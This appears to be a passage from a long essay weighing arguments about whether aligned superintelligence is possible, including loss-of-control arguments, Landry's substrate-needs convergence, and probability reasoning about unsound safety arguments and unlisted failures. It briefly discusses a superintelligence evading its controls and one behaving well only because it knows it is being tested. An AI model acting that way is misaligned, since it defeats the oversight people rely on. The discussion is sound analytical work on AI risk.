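1. To control a system, people need a model of it that is good enough to anticipate what it does.
2. A superintelligence would be too complex for any model that people could make.
3. Whatever their model leaves out will matter sooner or later.
4. People will therefore lose control of any superintelligence.

In a summary of Yampolskiy's 2022 paper, von Wendt and Ellen cite the good regulator theorem, a 1970 result that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", and add that people can't model superintelligent systems. But "model" has a much weaker meaning in this theorem than in ordinary speech. Roughly, the simplest of the best possible regulators always responds in the same way to the same state, and many states can share a response. For example, the switch in an electric kettle has only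 two positions but controls the boiling of more than 10^25 water molecules.

Unlike a kettle, however, a superintelligence might look for ways around its controls. If it does, the third premise is quite plausible. But it would do so only if it wanted something that its controllers don't, so the argument assumes that the system is misaligned. This is a good reason not to rely on restraining a misaligned superintelligence, but it does little to show that no aligned superintelligence could exist.

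### Machines that sustain themselves

The philosopher Forrest Landry has an argument that allows the system to start out aligned. Remmelt Ellen has spent years explaining it to AI safety researchers, under the name "substrate needs convergence" (a substrate is the physical material of a system). It is a fuller version of the argument about temperatures and pressures in *The Control Problem*. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of one of Landry's dialogues, calls long-term alignment from outside "strictly impossible". *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets out the reasoning in nine steps, which come to this:

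1. No system can sense, model or control its surroundings completely. A superintelligence that repairs, upgrades and copies its own parts will therefore have effects that it did not foresee.
2. Some of these effects will be parts that grow or spread more than the system intended.
3. Natural selection will favour those parts.
4. Holding them back forever takes more control than any system can have.
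5. Growth will therefore gradually displace the system's original goals.
6. Machines and living things need incompatible conditions, and machines will win the competition.
7. Machines will therefore end all biological life, whatever goals they started with.

Critics and defenders agree that the argument depends on the claim that no system can have enough control. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* aims only to make this claim plausible and leaves the proof to others. When a reader asked where to find the proof, a defender answered that people must first spend a lot of time on the shape of the argument. That answer may be sincere, but outsiders should not give much weight to a proof they can't inspect.

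The essay supports the claim with a comparison from physics. The molecules in a gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so the pressure is easy to predict. When three bodies orbit one another, small measurement errors grow exponentially, so nobody can predict the bodies' paths far ahead. If the world is more like the three bodies than the gas, a superintelligence can't foresee the consequences of its actions.

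However, a system can control what it can't predict if it can keep making corrections. The James Webb Space Telescope is itself in a three-body situation, on an unstable orbit that depends on the gravity of both the Sun and the Earth. It would drift away if its operators didn't correct its course with a small thruster burn every few weeks.

A simple model shows what the claim about control requires. Let x be the number of runaway parts in the system. Suppose m new ones appear each day, existing ones multiply at a rate r, and the system finds and removes them at a rate c. Then dx/dt = m + (r − c)x. If c is greater than r, the number settles at m/(c − r). For example, with one new part a day, 5% daily growth and 15% daily removal, it settles at ten. If c is less than r, the number grows without limit. Landry and Ellen's argument therefore requires c to fall below r eventually, whatever the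 system does.

Their best reason is that selection also favours parts that are hard to detect, as it favours cancer cells that evade the immune system. A superintelligence could, however, make new variants very rare by storing its software with error-correcting codes and restoring any copy that changes. A defender of the argument accepts that this works for individual bits, but doubts that it would work for a machine that constantly learns and rebuilds its hardware, or for a whole automated economy. He mentions the Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight, although the manufacturer and its regulator both had procedures that should have prevented it. His doubt is reasonable, but the Boeing case shows that small errors sometimes get through, and the argument holds only if they would get through every possible system of control.

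The claim that machines and living things need incompatible conditions is also weaker than it looks. Chip factories use temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person, but they use them inside sealed equipment, and people work in the same building.

Even if every step were sound, the argument would not cover every design. *Substrate Needs Convergence* restricts it to machine ecosystems that are fully self-sufficient and persist over time. The argument therefore does not apply to a superintelligence that needs people to supply its electricity and spare parts, or to one that runs for a month and then stops.

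One commenter argued that if humans can work out that an aligned superintelligence will drift, the system can too, and it would shut itself down. The commenter compared it to a villager who learns that a werewolf's bite will make him kill everyone he loves at the next full moon, and who would kill himself first. A critic objected that the system might have other goals it would rather pursue. This is possible, but the argument that aligned systems will drift was supposed to hold even for a system that begins with the right priorities. The drift it describes is also gradual, which leaves the system time to shut itself down, and a system that does so is minimally aligned.

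### Predicting a more intelligent system

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard prediction as a more basic problem than alignment, because people can't know that a system is aligned unless they can tell what it will work towards. They don't ask for a forecast of every action. They want a method that establishes whether the system's behaviour will lead to an outcome in some target set, such as the outcomes in which humanity survives. They argue that there can be no such method:

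1. No intelligent system can be certain of the result of its own deliberation before it deliberates.
2. A method for predicting whether a system is safe has to be simpler than the system.
3. A sufficiently intelligent system can use any method simpler than itself, so it could apply this one to its own deliberations about doing harm.
4. It would then know the result in advance, which contradicts the first premise.

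The first premise is plausible for the whole result of a deliberation but not for every feature of it. Someone about to multiply 3,482 by 7,196 doesn't know the answer but knows it will be even. Likewise, a system that chooses only from a list of approved options can be certain that its choice will be on the list. Whether the result is in the target set is one feature of it, so Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum need the much stronger premise that a system can't be certain even of that. Their remarks about weighing reasons don't support this stronger premise.

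Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that the argument does not apply to probabilistic predictions. People often predict their own decisions with high confidence, for instance that they won't have ice cream for dinner. But they reply that with stakes this high, a prediction should come with a provable margin of error, and that nobody can provide one for the kinds of system likely to become generally intelligent. They also take the good regulator theorem to mean that a controller must match the AI in structure, which would make it as dangerous as the AI. The kettle switch is a counterexample to that reading, but their point about margins of error fairly describes current methods.

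If they are right that prediction is impossible, nobody can verify that a superintelligence is aligned, but an aligned one could still exist. They avoid this gap by calling a system "safe" only if people knew beforehand that it would be harmless. That is a sensible standard for deciding whether to deploy a system, but not for determining which systems are possible.

### Ants and the limits of human concepts

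Even if people could make a superintelligence follow their instructions, they might not be able to give it sensible ones. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and Oxford, thinks it would have options that nobody has imagined and that human concepts fit badly. He can't give an example, since a human would have had to imagine it. So in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans, and writes seven short memoirs by those humans.

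In one memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but they never study disease, so they are helpless when colonies start to die. In another, the humans find killing anteaters so satisfying that they farm them, release them beside the colonies and kill them there. Some humans understand disease but may only give the ants information, and nobody can explain infection to an ant. Others may take only actions that ants would recognise, so they can steer an infected ant away from the colony but can't develop an antifungal. In another memoir, the ant hill is sacred and must never change, and humans fill other planets with laboratories to protect it. In the last, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light.

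If the ants limit humans to doing what ants understand, they lose most of what humans could do for them, but otherwise they can't tell whether the results are what they wanted.

This is a strong argument against easy confidence in full alignment, but it gives little support to the claim that minimal alignment is impossible. In most of the memoirs, the ants die of a disease that would have killed them even without humans. Only the anteater farms leave the ants worse off than they would have been without humans, and the ants with the sacred hill may be the safest animals that ever lived.

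The comparison also overlooks that humans, unlike ants, can forbid anything that would kill them, by whatever means, without being able to list the means. Conitzer could answer that even the concept of death may not apply clearly. Philosophers already disagree about whether someone has died if a machine copies her mind and destroys her body. He suggests that aligning a superintelligence really well might require solving every problem in philosophy, but he does not call the task hopeless. When computer scientists learn that a problem is NP-complete, which means they expect no fast and exact method for it, they often look for solutions that are good enough and find them.

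### Arguments that an aligned superintelligence could exist

In 2024, a writer who goes by the name Roko published a nonconstructive proof on the forum LessWrong, meaning a proof that something exists which gives no way to find it. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Consider every state of the world that some group of humans could in principle bring about with their hands and voices. There are finitely many, so at least one is the best by whatever ranking people choose.
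2. Some pattern of responses to incoming information would bring that state about.
3. A large enough lookup table can contain any such pattern, and a finite circuit can implement the table.
4. A machine that brings about the best possible outcome is an aligned superintelligence.
5. Aligned superintelligence is therefore possible.

The main problem is the fourth premise, which defines superintelligence by its good outcome. The argument therefore shows only that something could produce a good outcome, and calls that thing superintelligent. People who think aligned superintelligence is impossible use "superintelligence" to mean something with vastly superhuman abilities, and they worry that those abilities can't coexist with a good outcome. Roko has a partial defence, because finding the best outcome that any human actions could achieve would take far more skill than any human has. But a table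 could contain the right moves for that one purpose and be useless for anything else.

Another objection is that people want the world to stay good, not just to reach a good state at one moment, and staying good is a property of a process. Roko replied that the argument works equally well for processes. This is right for any fixed length of time, since there are also finitely many histories of that length, and one can rank them instead of states.

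A table of this kind could not physically exist, because it would need more rows than there are atoms in the universe. A real machine also gives off heat and takes time to compute, which affects the world it is meant to steer. Roko answered that the table is a mathematical object and that a compact approximation could do the same job. Perhaps it could, but the proof shows at most that aligned superintelligence is logically possible, which few people doubted.

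Roko's second argument comes closer to showing physical possibility. It assumes that for every human there could be a machine whose behaviour no practical test could tell apart from that human's. If such machines replaced the people who run the world one at a time, no replacement could change how things turned out, because the rest of the world would then have served as a test that told the machine from the person. So a system made entirely of machines could govern exactly as humans would. Starting instead with the best team that up to ten billion possible humans could form would give a more capable system.

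The assumption has to be very strong, because each replacement may change the chance of disaster by an amount too small for any test to detect, and over billions of replacements these changes can add up to a large one. Roko also suggests a test lasting about a year, but the machines would have to stay faithful for as long as they governed. And a system that does exactly what human governments would have done is no safer than they are. Still, if brains are physical systems that other machines can imitate, the argument is a good reason to think that large organisations of kind, humanlike AIs are physically possible. It is less clear that such an organisation would be far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

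A simpler argument for minimal alignment came up in the discussion of Roko's proof. A system that is better than humans at everything is also better at refraining from action, so it could choose to do nothing harmful. One participant objected that a system which disables itself is no longer a superintelligence. But nothing in the definition of a superintelligence requires it to use every ability it has, just as a chess grandmaster who declines a game is still a grandmaster. The broadest impossibility claim is therefore probably false by the minimal standard, although a system that refrained from everything would be no more useful than Yudkowsky's sponge.

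Others reply that one working design is enough to show that alignment is possible. This is logically correct, but in practice it also matters who builds which designs. A world running one aligned design and ten misaligned ones may still be in great danger.

### Why existence gives no path

Chess shows how little an existence proof may help. A short proof establishes that in any position, either White can force a win, or Black can, or each can force at least a draw, but it doesn't tell anyone what to play on the first move. Roko's lookup table has the same defect, because filling in a row requires knowing the best response to that situation, which is the problem people wanted to solve.

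One commenter tried to give a constructive argument, in ten steps, that alignment is possible. The AI would predict what a fair sample of people would say about each possible state of the world after long reflection, discount its uncertain predictions heavily, and pursue the state with the highest score. But the first step is to build a superintelligence that models people and the world extremely accurately, and in the other steps the commenter assumes that it will do what its designers specify.

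Roko objected that searching for the highest score is dangerous. Parents can safely choose the best of twenty local childminders by quality and cost, but if they searched every possible arrangement of matter in a box of eight cubic metres, the winner would probably be something monstrous that happened to score well. The commenter answered that the system should become more cautious as the search grows wider. That may be the right idea, but someone still has to work out correctly how much caution is enough before the search begins.

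### From "no one has found a way" to "there is no way"

It is also a mistake to infer that safe superintelligence is impossible because nobody knows how to control it. Von Wendt and Ellen, summarizing Yampolskiy, write that nobody has a working control mechanism for superintelligence, "or even an idea for a prototype which might work", and later that no safe design exists. A commenter replied that the arguments connecting these two claims prove nothing about impossibility. The arguments cover two extremes, an AI that obeys every order and an AI that makes every decision, and reject everything in the middle because it guarantees neither safety nor control, even though a design can work without a guarantee.

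How strongly a failed search for a way to align superintelligence suggests that none exists depends on how likely the search was to find one if it did. Suppose someone starts with a 50% credence that aligned superintelligence is impossible, and thinks that if it were possible, researchers would have had a 10% chance of finding a way by now. Their failure should raise her credence to 1/(2 − 0.1), or about 53%. To reach 99.99%, she would have to think that researchers would almost certainly have found a way by now if there were one.

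Computer science provided an example in October 2026. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Most experts believed that no algorithm could lower either exponent.

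*3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, reproduces a draft from two years earlier giving the reasons for this belief. Many people had tried and failed, which the writer called "not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting". Each problem also had 15 to 20 equivalents, so a breakthrough on any of them would have been a breakthrough on all. The writer admitted that the belief had weaker support for both problems than the belief that P ≠ NP (that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly), but held it for both anyway.

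*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses, using an algorithm that Anthropic's AI model Claude had discovered. The exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) built on this work, giving a different fast algorithm for 3SUM and extending the result to sums of any fixed odd number of terms. Also in October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* used a computer-checked proof to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a similar belief about a famous problem in logic.

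Before any of this, Vassilevska Williams and a student had tried the approach that eventually worked. They applied it to several mathematical objects, it failed on each, and the student's notes sat untouched from 2023. Vassilevska Williams says they were very close, but at the time their failures looked the same as they would have if no solution existed.

The connections between the problems had made the hypotheses look well supported, but they also meant that one new algorithm refuted a whole family of conjectures. Several arguments against alignment are connected in a similar way, because they assume that safety must be perfect or certain. Showing that this assumption is unnecessary would weaken all of them.

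The refutation was also narrow, which shows that an impossibility claim can be false and still be nearly right for practical purposes. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1% of the steps, even if the new method adds no overhead. To halve the work, the list would need 2^1250 numbers.

People who conclude from failed attempts that something is impossible are sometimes right. Ancient Greek mathematicians wanted to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a straightedge and compass. Starting from a length of 1, these tools can produce only lengths that can be calculated by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. For a circle of radius 1, the square needs a side of √π. If that length were constructible, π would be the solution of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, and in 1882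 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that it is not. The Paris Academy of Sciences had stopped reading proposed solutions in 1775, more than a century before the proof.

Lindemann's proof works because the permitted tools are completely specified and everything they can make has a property that √π lacks. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways to build a mind, or has identified a property shared by all superintelligences that rules out alignment. In this respect alignment is more like 3SUM before October 2026. The case for impossibility is arguably weaker for alignment than it was for 3SUM, since researchers had at least agreed on exactly what would count as solving 3SUM.

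Even the proof that the circle cannot be squared gives only limited support to the view that alignment is impossible. It rules out an exact construction with compass and straightedge, but a draughtsman who uses 355/113 for π will get the area right to about one part in twelve million. If perfect alignment is similarly impossible, a very good approximation might still keep everyone alive.

Optimists should worry that a proposed design for an aligned superintelligence, unlike a proposed algorithm for 3SUM, may come without a proof that other people can check. The many failed attempts at 3SUM also did no harm, whereas people may not survive a failed attempt to build an aligned superintelligence.

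## Giving probability to errors and failures nobody has listed

An argument about superintelligence may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed, and a list of the ways a system could fail may leave one out. People can estimate how likely such a mistake or omission is without being able to describe it, and they can use probability theory to combine that estimate with their other beliefs.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

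Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from a simple identity. Let X be an event, such as a catastrophe, and let A mean that a given argument about X is sound. Either A is true or it isn't, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability of two things together is the probability of the second times the probability of the first given the second. Writing P(X | A) for the probability of X given A, this makes

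P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).

An expert who calculates a risk supplies only P(X | A), the probability of the event if the calculation is sound. The calculation can't fully allow for the chance that it is unsound, so whoever uses it has to estimate the other terms.

Suppose a developer argues that a system has a 0.01% chance of failing. A reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, and that if it is unsound, the system has a 20% chance of failing. Her probability of failure should be 0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05, or about 1%. This is about a hundred times the developer's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Improving the design until the calculated risk was zero would therefore hardly change her total, while halving the chance that the argument is unsound would roughly halve it.

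The formula also applies to an impossibility claim. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that some impossibility proof is correct and applies to real systems, in which case aligned superintelligence is certainly impossible. If the proof is wrong or doesn't apply, she still gives impossibility a 10% chance for other reasons. Her total is 1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 37%. To reach Yampolskiy's 99.99% with the same 10%, she would have to put the chance that the proof is wrong or doesn't apply at about one in 9,000.

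Few arguments are that reliable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious error is probably higher. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, although the arithmetic is easy and lives depend on it.

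To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and a calculation. Each can fail separately:

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which also heats the Earth.
- **Model.** The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they left out the contribution of one form of lithium.
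- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

If errors in the calculation are independent of errors in the theory and the model, then P(A) is the product of three probabilities: that the theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculation is correct. For example, a reader might reach the 30% above by giving an impossibility proof 95% for its theory, 35% for its model and 90% for its calculation. If a computer then checks every line of the proof, the last figure rises to nearly 100%, but the product rises only to about 33%. Most of the doubt about such proofs concerns the model, meaning whether the programs in the theorem resemble anything a developer would build.

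### The Large Hadron Collider

In 2008, as physicists prepared to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, some people feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. One of the physicists' main reassurances was that cosmic rays have always caused such collisions, many at much higher energies, without destroying the Moon or the stars. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main analysis of the black-hole risk, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Even if the physics does imply a probability that low, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the physics is vastly greater.

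The safety argument for an earlier American collider had already contained a mistake. One influential analysis put the risk that it would produce a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the analysis. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument relied too heavily on the Earth's survival. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however dangerous such collisions are. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the collider was apparently safe despite the flaw.

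Mangano's analysis with Steven Giddings was better protected against error because it had three layers. Black holes of this kind should evaporate at once. If they don't, they should keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced ones that got stuck in the Earth. If they also lose their charge, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

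Ord and colleagues asked how reliable the whole argument had to be. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of disaster had to be below about 1.5 × 10^−7, since the Earth then had 6.5 billion people. Even if the argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the probability of disaster given that it was unsound still had to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not settle the question.

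A figure below 0.15% seems easier to defend than Ord and colleagues allow. Even if the safety argument failed, a catastrophe would still require a black hole to form, remain stable and grow quickly. Ord and colleagues use similar reasoning when they consider whether their method would forbid someone to drop a pencil. They answer that dropping it has no plausible way of destroying the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The collider is a less extreme case, since physicists had at least described a mechanism, though a speculative one.

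With superintelligence, the mechanism for disaster is much less speculative, because a very capable system that pursues the wrong goal could do enormous harm without any new physics. This makes it much harder to argue that a disaster would be very unlikely if the safety argument failed. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a related point about "Pascal's mugging", the worry that tiny probabilities of huge harms would forbid almost everything. That worry does not arise for AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny.

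Ord and colleagues also apply their method to their own paper. Suppose a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take that figure at face value, and a 10% chance that they are right to raise it to one in a million, the combined estimate is 0.9 × 10^−9 + 0.1 × 10^−6. This is about one in ten million, which is still about a hundred times the original.

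### What to fall back on

Possible errors in an argument usually don't cancel out, even though a mistaken argument might overstate a risk as easily as understate it. The blogger Scott Alexander explains why in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. Suppose a statistical model gives the incumbent in an election only a one in a billion chance of losing, and a voter knows nothing else about the race. If the model has a bug, her credence returns to about 50%, where it was before she saw the model, rather than moving slightly above or below the model's number. Allowing for a possible bug therefore moves her credence towards 50%.

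If Bob is one of a billion players in a lottery, his chance of winning is one in a billion. That estimate holds even if we have misunderstood how the lottery works, because a rigged lottery is no more likely to favour Bob than anyone else. A very small probability can therefore be reasonable if we would assign it even without the argument for it.

Alexander's point implies that someone who is 99% confident that an argument A is sound can use it to lower the probability of X by a factor of at most 100, since P(X) can't be less than P(X | not A) × 0.01. He gives the example of a creationist who calculated that the odds against a living cell forming by chance were 10^4,478,296 to one, and inferred that God must have made it. The arithmetic may be right for proteins that come together at random, but biologists don't think cells arose that way. The same objection applies to Yao's figure of 2^1,000,000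 samples, which assumes a random search.

People disagree a great deal about what probability to fall back on when an argument about superintelligence fails. Some think very few of the countless possible systems would lead to a good outcome. Others compare a superintelligence to a new kind of aircraft, which engineers can usually get to work. In the example of the developer's safety argument, a reader who thinks failure 99% likely if the argument is unsound ends up with a total of 5%, and one who thinks it 1% likely ends up with 0.06%. They agree about the argument and its chance of being unsound, but their estimates differ by a factor of more than 80. If the impossibility proof has a 30% chance of holding, someone who thinks impossibility 1% likely if the proof fails ends up at about 31%, and someone who thinks it 80% likely ends up at 86%. In such cases, discussing the argument further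 won't bring the two people much closer.

### Something else

Lists of hypotheses also need an allowance for the hypotheses they leave out. In a discussion published in 1962, which the blog post *G.A. Barnard* reproduces, the statistician George Barnard objected that the probabilities of a set of hypotheses add up to one only if the set is complete, and that nobody can ever list every hypothesis. Leonard Savage, a leading advocate of treating probabilities as degrees of belief, replied that one can always complete the list by adding "something else". The philosopher Abner Shimony later called this added hypothesis the catch-all.

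Barnard asked how likely a penny is to come up heads given "something else". There is no answer, so it is unclear how the result of a toss should change the probability of the catch-all. Dennis Lindley, who sided with Savage, said he gave the unlisted hypotheses a small probability ε and treated his other conclusions as conditional on none of them being true. Barnard pointed out that ε could be anything up to one, and that the "choice of letter has an emotional significance." Egon Pearson, who also took part, said jokingly that people know at the start that their probabilities are conditional but forget it when they reach the answer.

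Lindley's approach is legitimate, and safety engineers use it whenever they calculate the risk from the hazards on their list. Reporting the result as the whole risk is a mistake. In experiments, people tend to give too little probability to whatever a list leaves out, although Savage thought that the probability of "something else" was usually "definitely very small".

Shimony recommended leaving the catch-all out of calculations, and many later philosophers have thought it impossible to give it a sensible probability, because nobody knows what it contains. Chloé de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that people can know a lot about a possibility without being able to describe it. Someone who receives a wrapped book might have thought only of novels and poetry. If she knows that the giver loves experimental literature, she has good reason to think the book is something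 else, even if she can't say what. Similarly, an engineer who knows that the last five systems of a certain type each failed in a way nobody had listed has evidence about the sixth. Statisticians can use how often new kinds of failure turn up to estimate how many remain unseen.

### Where the freed probability goes

Suppose a team lists four ways in which a system could fail and gives each a 5% chance of being the first to occur. The team also gives a 30% chance that the first failure will be something not on the list, and a 50% chance that the system won't fail at all. Unlisted failures then account for more than half of the 50% probability of failure.

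If the team learns that one of the listed failures can't happen, the standard rule for learning from evidence spreads its 5% over all the remaining possibilities in proportion to their probabilities. The catch-all rises from 30% to 0.3/0.95, or 31.6%, and the total probability of failure falls only from 50% to about 47%. If the team rules out all four, the catch-all rises to 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, which is then the whole probability of failure.

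Fixing a failure is slightly different from learning that it was never possible. In 5% of cases, the first failure on the list would have happened before any other. Once the team has fixed it, the system might run without trouble in those cases, or it might fail in some other way. Suppose the team fixes all four listed failures. If the system then always ran without trouble in the cases where one of the four would have come first, the chance of failure would be exactly 30%. If unlisted failures were as common in those cases as in the rest, it would be 37.5%. The chance of failure is therefore at least 30%, unless the fixes also prevent some of the unlisted failures, and it would be higher if the fixes introduced new ones.

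Doubt about whether the list of possible failures is complete can matter more than any one counterexample. If a critic describes a realistic failure and the developer then answers it, the critic should become only a little more confident in the system. He can consistently still think it has a large chance of failing, because most of that chance never depended on his example.

A team can make its list look complete by using broad headings. "The system pursues the wrong goal" and "the system pursues the right goal badly" may together cover nearly every failure, but they are too broad to test. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, by the philosopher Samuel Ruhmkorff, makes this point about scientific theories. A theory and its denial always cover every possibility, but the denial includes so many different theories that it predicts nothing in particular. Scientists therefore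 get no credit for completing a list this way.

### Unconceived alternatives

Scientists often reach a theory by ruling out its rivals until one explanation remains. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that this is unreliable for fundamental theories, because scientists regularly overlook serious rivals. Darwin, for example, thought that parents' bodies directly produced the matching features in their offspring. It did not occur to him that both sets of features might have a common cause, now known to be genetic material. Stanford found similar oversights by Francis Galton and August Weismann. He concluded that today's best theories probably also have unconceived rivals that fit the evidence equally well.

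If he is right, eliminating rivals can raise a theory's probability only so far. Suppose the best theory has a probability of 40%, the catch-all 40%, and the other listed theories 20%. When scientists eliminate those other theories, the first two rise in proportion, to 50% each. In general, a theory with probability h can reach at most h/(h + c), where c is the probability of the catch-all, unless some evidence counts against the catch-all itself. If an unconceived theory is probably at least as plausible as the best one, then c is at least about as large as h, and the best theory can't get much above one half.

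Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, accepts that individual scientists are bad at noticing alternatives but denies that there must be many to notice. Being bad at spotting tigers doesn't mean that there is usually a tiger nearby. He also thinks that Stanford's sample is biased. Stanford studied theories that scientists later replaced, and the replacement for such a theory is almost always one that nobody had thought of when scientists accepted the original. We would therefore expect Stanford's examples even if most current theories had no serious rivals left to discover.

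Ruhmkorff's criticism matters for AI because what past failures suggest about future ones depends on how many kinds of failure are possible. If a type of system can fail in only five ways and engineers have found and fixed four, only one is left. If it can fail in thousands of ways, finding those four suggests that many more surprises will follow. A collection of AI systems that failed unexpectedly has the same bias as Stanford's sample unless it also includes the systems that didn't.

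But Ruhmkorff says that anyone who relies on elimination still needs some reason to think unconceived alternatives are rare, and he does not claim to have shown that they are. A safety claim about a superintelligence needs such a reason too, and it can't come from experience with earlier superintelligences because there are none.

Ruhmkorff's later paper compares scientists to the masons of a cathedral, who never see the finished building. Evidence that scientists had considered every serious alternative may come only generations later, as their theories survive long and vigorous attempts to replace them. Until then, he thinks, scientists may reasonably be either optimistic or pessimistic, partly because many would work less well if they had to regard their theories as probably false. Even if this is reasonable in science, it doesn't apply to people deciding whether to deploy a superintelligence.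 While a mistaken theory can still motivate good research, wrongly believing that a system is safe could kill the people who were supposed to learn from the mistake.

### When nobody can think of an alternative

Failing to find alternatives to a theory can be evidence for it. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) consider a theory that scientists can't yet test, such as string theory. They prove that if scientists search for an alternative and find none, the theory becomes more likely to fit all future observations.

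The argument depends on how many alternatives to the theory exist, which nobody knows. If there are few, scientists are more likely to search without finding one, and their existing theory is more likely to be right. A failed search therefore raises the probability that there are few alternatives, which in turn raises the probability of the theory. Dawid and colleagues need only modest assumptions, for example that one isn't certain there are infinitely many alternatives, and that having more alternatives never makes a failed search more likely.

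But scientists may also find nothing because the problem is too hard for them. Suppose there are equally likely to be few or many alternatives, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, regardless of how many alternatives there are. The invented figures below give the probability of finding nothing in each case.

| | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Few alternatives | 80% | 95% |
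| Many alternatives | 10% | 90% |

Finding no alternatives raises the probability that few exist from 50% to about 64%. If the theory has an 80% chance of being right when there are few alternatives and a 20% chance when there are many, its probability rises from 50% to 58%. The probability that the problem is hard rises more, from 50% to 67%. Dawid and colleagues say that this rival explanation for finding no alternatives weakens the argument. They suggest estimating the number of alternatives from the record of similar theories that later passed their tests, but they have not worked out this part formally.

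Good behavior in every test is not enough to support a no-alternatives argument that a superintelligence is safe. The argument requires that developers can think of no explanation except that the system shares their goals, and there is a well-known alternative: the system behaves well because it knows that people are testing it. Ruling out that explanation would help, but it would still leave those that nobody has thought of, and for a superintelligence these might well be hard to think of.

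The same doubt applies to the failed search for a way to align a superintelligence, which may show only that the problem is hard.

### When somebody thinks of something new

Suppose the team with the four listed failures now thinks of a fifth and gives it a probability of 10%. The standard rule for learning from evidence does not apply, because it needs to know what the team would have believed given the new possibility, and the team had no beliefs about a possibility that it had never considered. There are several ways to make room for the 10%:

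| | Four listed failures | New failure | Catch-all | No failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | | 30% | 50% |
| Take it all from the catch-all | 20% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Take it from everything in proportion | 18% | 10% | 27% | 45% |
| Keep the catch-all at 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 40% |

The philosopher John Earman calls the first method "shaving off" and contrasts it with resetting all of one's probabilities. The total probability of failure stays at 50% if the team shaves off the catch-all, but rises to 55% or 60% with the other methods. Some philosophers hold that the ratios between old probabilities must not change, a rule called reverse Bayesianism. The first two methods satisfy this rule for the listed failures and "no failure", but the last one does not.

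According to de Canson, a new possibility is always something that was already in the old catch-all and that somebody has learned to distinguish. When the person with the wrapped book first hears of short stories, she splits "something else" into "short stories" and "something else again". This favours shaving off as a starting point, but the discovery may also be evidence about how much else is missing. Ruhmkorff suggests that people who discover a good new theory might have reason to raise the catch-all's probability, because they have just learned that such theories exist.

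The best method depends on what the team expected. If the team assumed that a month of work would turn up one or two new failures, finding one is no surprise, and the shaving-off method is about right. If the team thought the list was complete and an outsider added a failure in five minutes, it should reconsider everything. The team must also be consistent, so if finding a new failure would raise its total probability of failure, a serious search that finds none should lower it.

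### Unknown solutions

For a claim that alignment is impossible, the catch-all covers solutions that nobody has listed. Suppose a pessimist lists four approaches to alignment, gives each a 5% chance of being the one that works, and gives a 30% chance to some unlisted approach working instead. That leaves 50% for impossibility. If he then refutes all four approaches, his credence in impossibility should rise to 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The other 37.5% belongs to unlisted approaches, which he can't refute one at a time because nobody has thought of them.

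Unknown reasons for safety also affect claims about a particular design. In the first example, if the safety argument was unsound, the system had only a 20% chance of failing and an 80% chance of working anyway, for reasons the developer didn't give.

A failure can happen without anyone having thought of it, but an alignment method normally helps only after somebody has found it. The possibility of an unknown solution therefore counts fully against the claim that aligned superintelligence is physically impossible, but much less against the claim that people won't build one in time. It also gives no reason to trust a design that people want to switch on tomorrow.

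### Probabilities without evidence

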